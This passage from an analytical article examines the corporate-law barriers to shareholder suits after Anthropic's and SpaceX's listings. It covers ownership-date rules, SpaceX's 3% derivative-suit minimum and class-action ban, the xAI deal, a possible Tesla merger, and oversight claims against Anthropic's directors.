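Listing does make it easier for earlier shareholders who relied on company tender offers to sue. Once a former engineer's shares trade on an exchange, she no longer needs the company's invitation to sell. She could sell most of them, keep a few and sue with much less at stake. Public shareholders' difficulty in suing over conduct before the listing will also matter less over time. By the end of November 2029, the usual time limit will have run out on nearly everything Anthropic's directors did before the listing, and public shareholders will be able to sue over most of the conduct still within the limit.

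At SpaceX, the date rule and the 3% minimum leave almost nobody able to sue. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. In June, SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's listing papers did not mention that xAI's co-founders had left after the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). The group thought the departures should have led SpaceX to examine what xAI was worth.

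A shareholder who believes that SpaceX paid too much for xAI cannot bring a derivative suit over the deal if she bought her shares in June, because she did not own them when the deal was made. If she has owned shares since January, she would now need 3% of the company to sue. For about four months, between the deal and the listing, she could apparently have sued with one share. A June buyer could still claim that the prospectus misled her, but only for her own loss and not as part of a class.

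A merger with Tesla would raise the same problem for decisions made after the listing. In October 2026 SpaceX confirmed that a committee of its board was evaluating a possible combination, and Tesla formed a committee to explore closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Musk runs both companies. Shareholders who thought the terms favoured him could normally bring a derivative suit, a class action or both. SpaceX's bylaws rule out class actions and require a 3% stake to bring a derivative suit, and Tesla has a 3% minimum too. With so much money involved, shareholders may well test the minimum over a merger before anyone tests it over AI safety.

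### Public filings, a share price and lawyers

Anthropic and SpaceX now have to make the regular public filings that OpenAI can avoid while it is private. The filings don't include board minutes, so a shareholder would still have to inspect Anthropic's records to find out what its directors knew.

Lawyers looking for clients can now watch a daily share price. SpaceX's shares fell more than 20% in the week after their June peak. The D&O Diary predicts that a serious fall at such a prominent company will attract plaintiffs' lawyers regardless of its bylaws. They may find mostly fraud claims, because a derivative claim requires a loss to the company, not just a lower share price. A lawyer who found such a loss at SpaceX could easily find people who owned its shares, but their combined holdings would have to reach $53 billion.

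A single share would be enough to bring an oversight claim against Anthropic's directors, provided that the shareholder bought it before the directors failed in their duty. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic's shares had been trading for 16 days. Someone who bought at the listing would have a good case by then only if, within those 16 days, the directors had ignored a serious warning and the company had suffered a large loss as a result.
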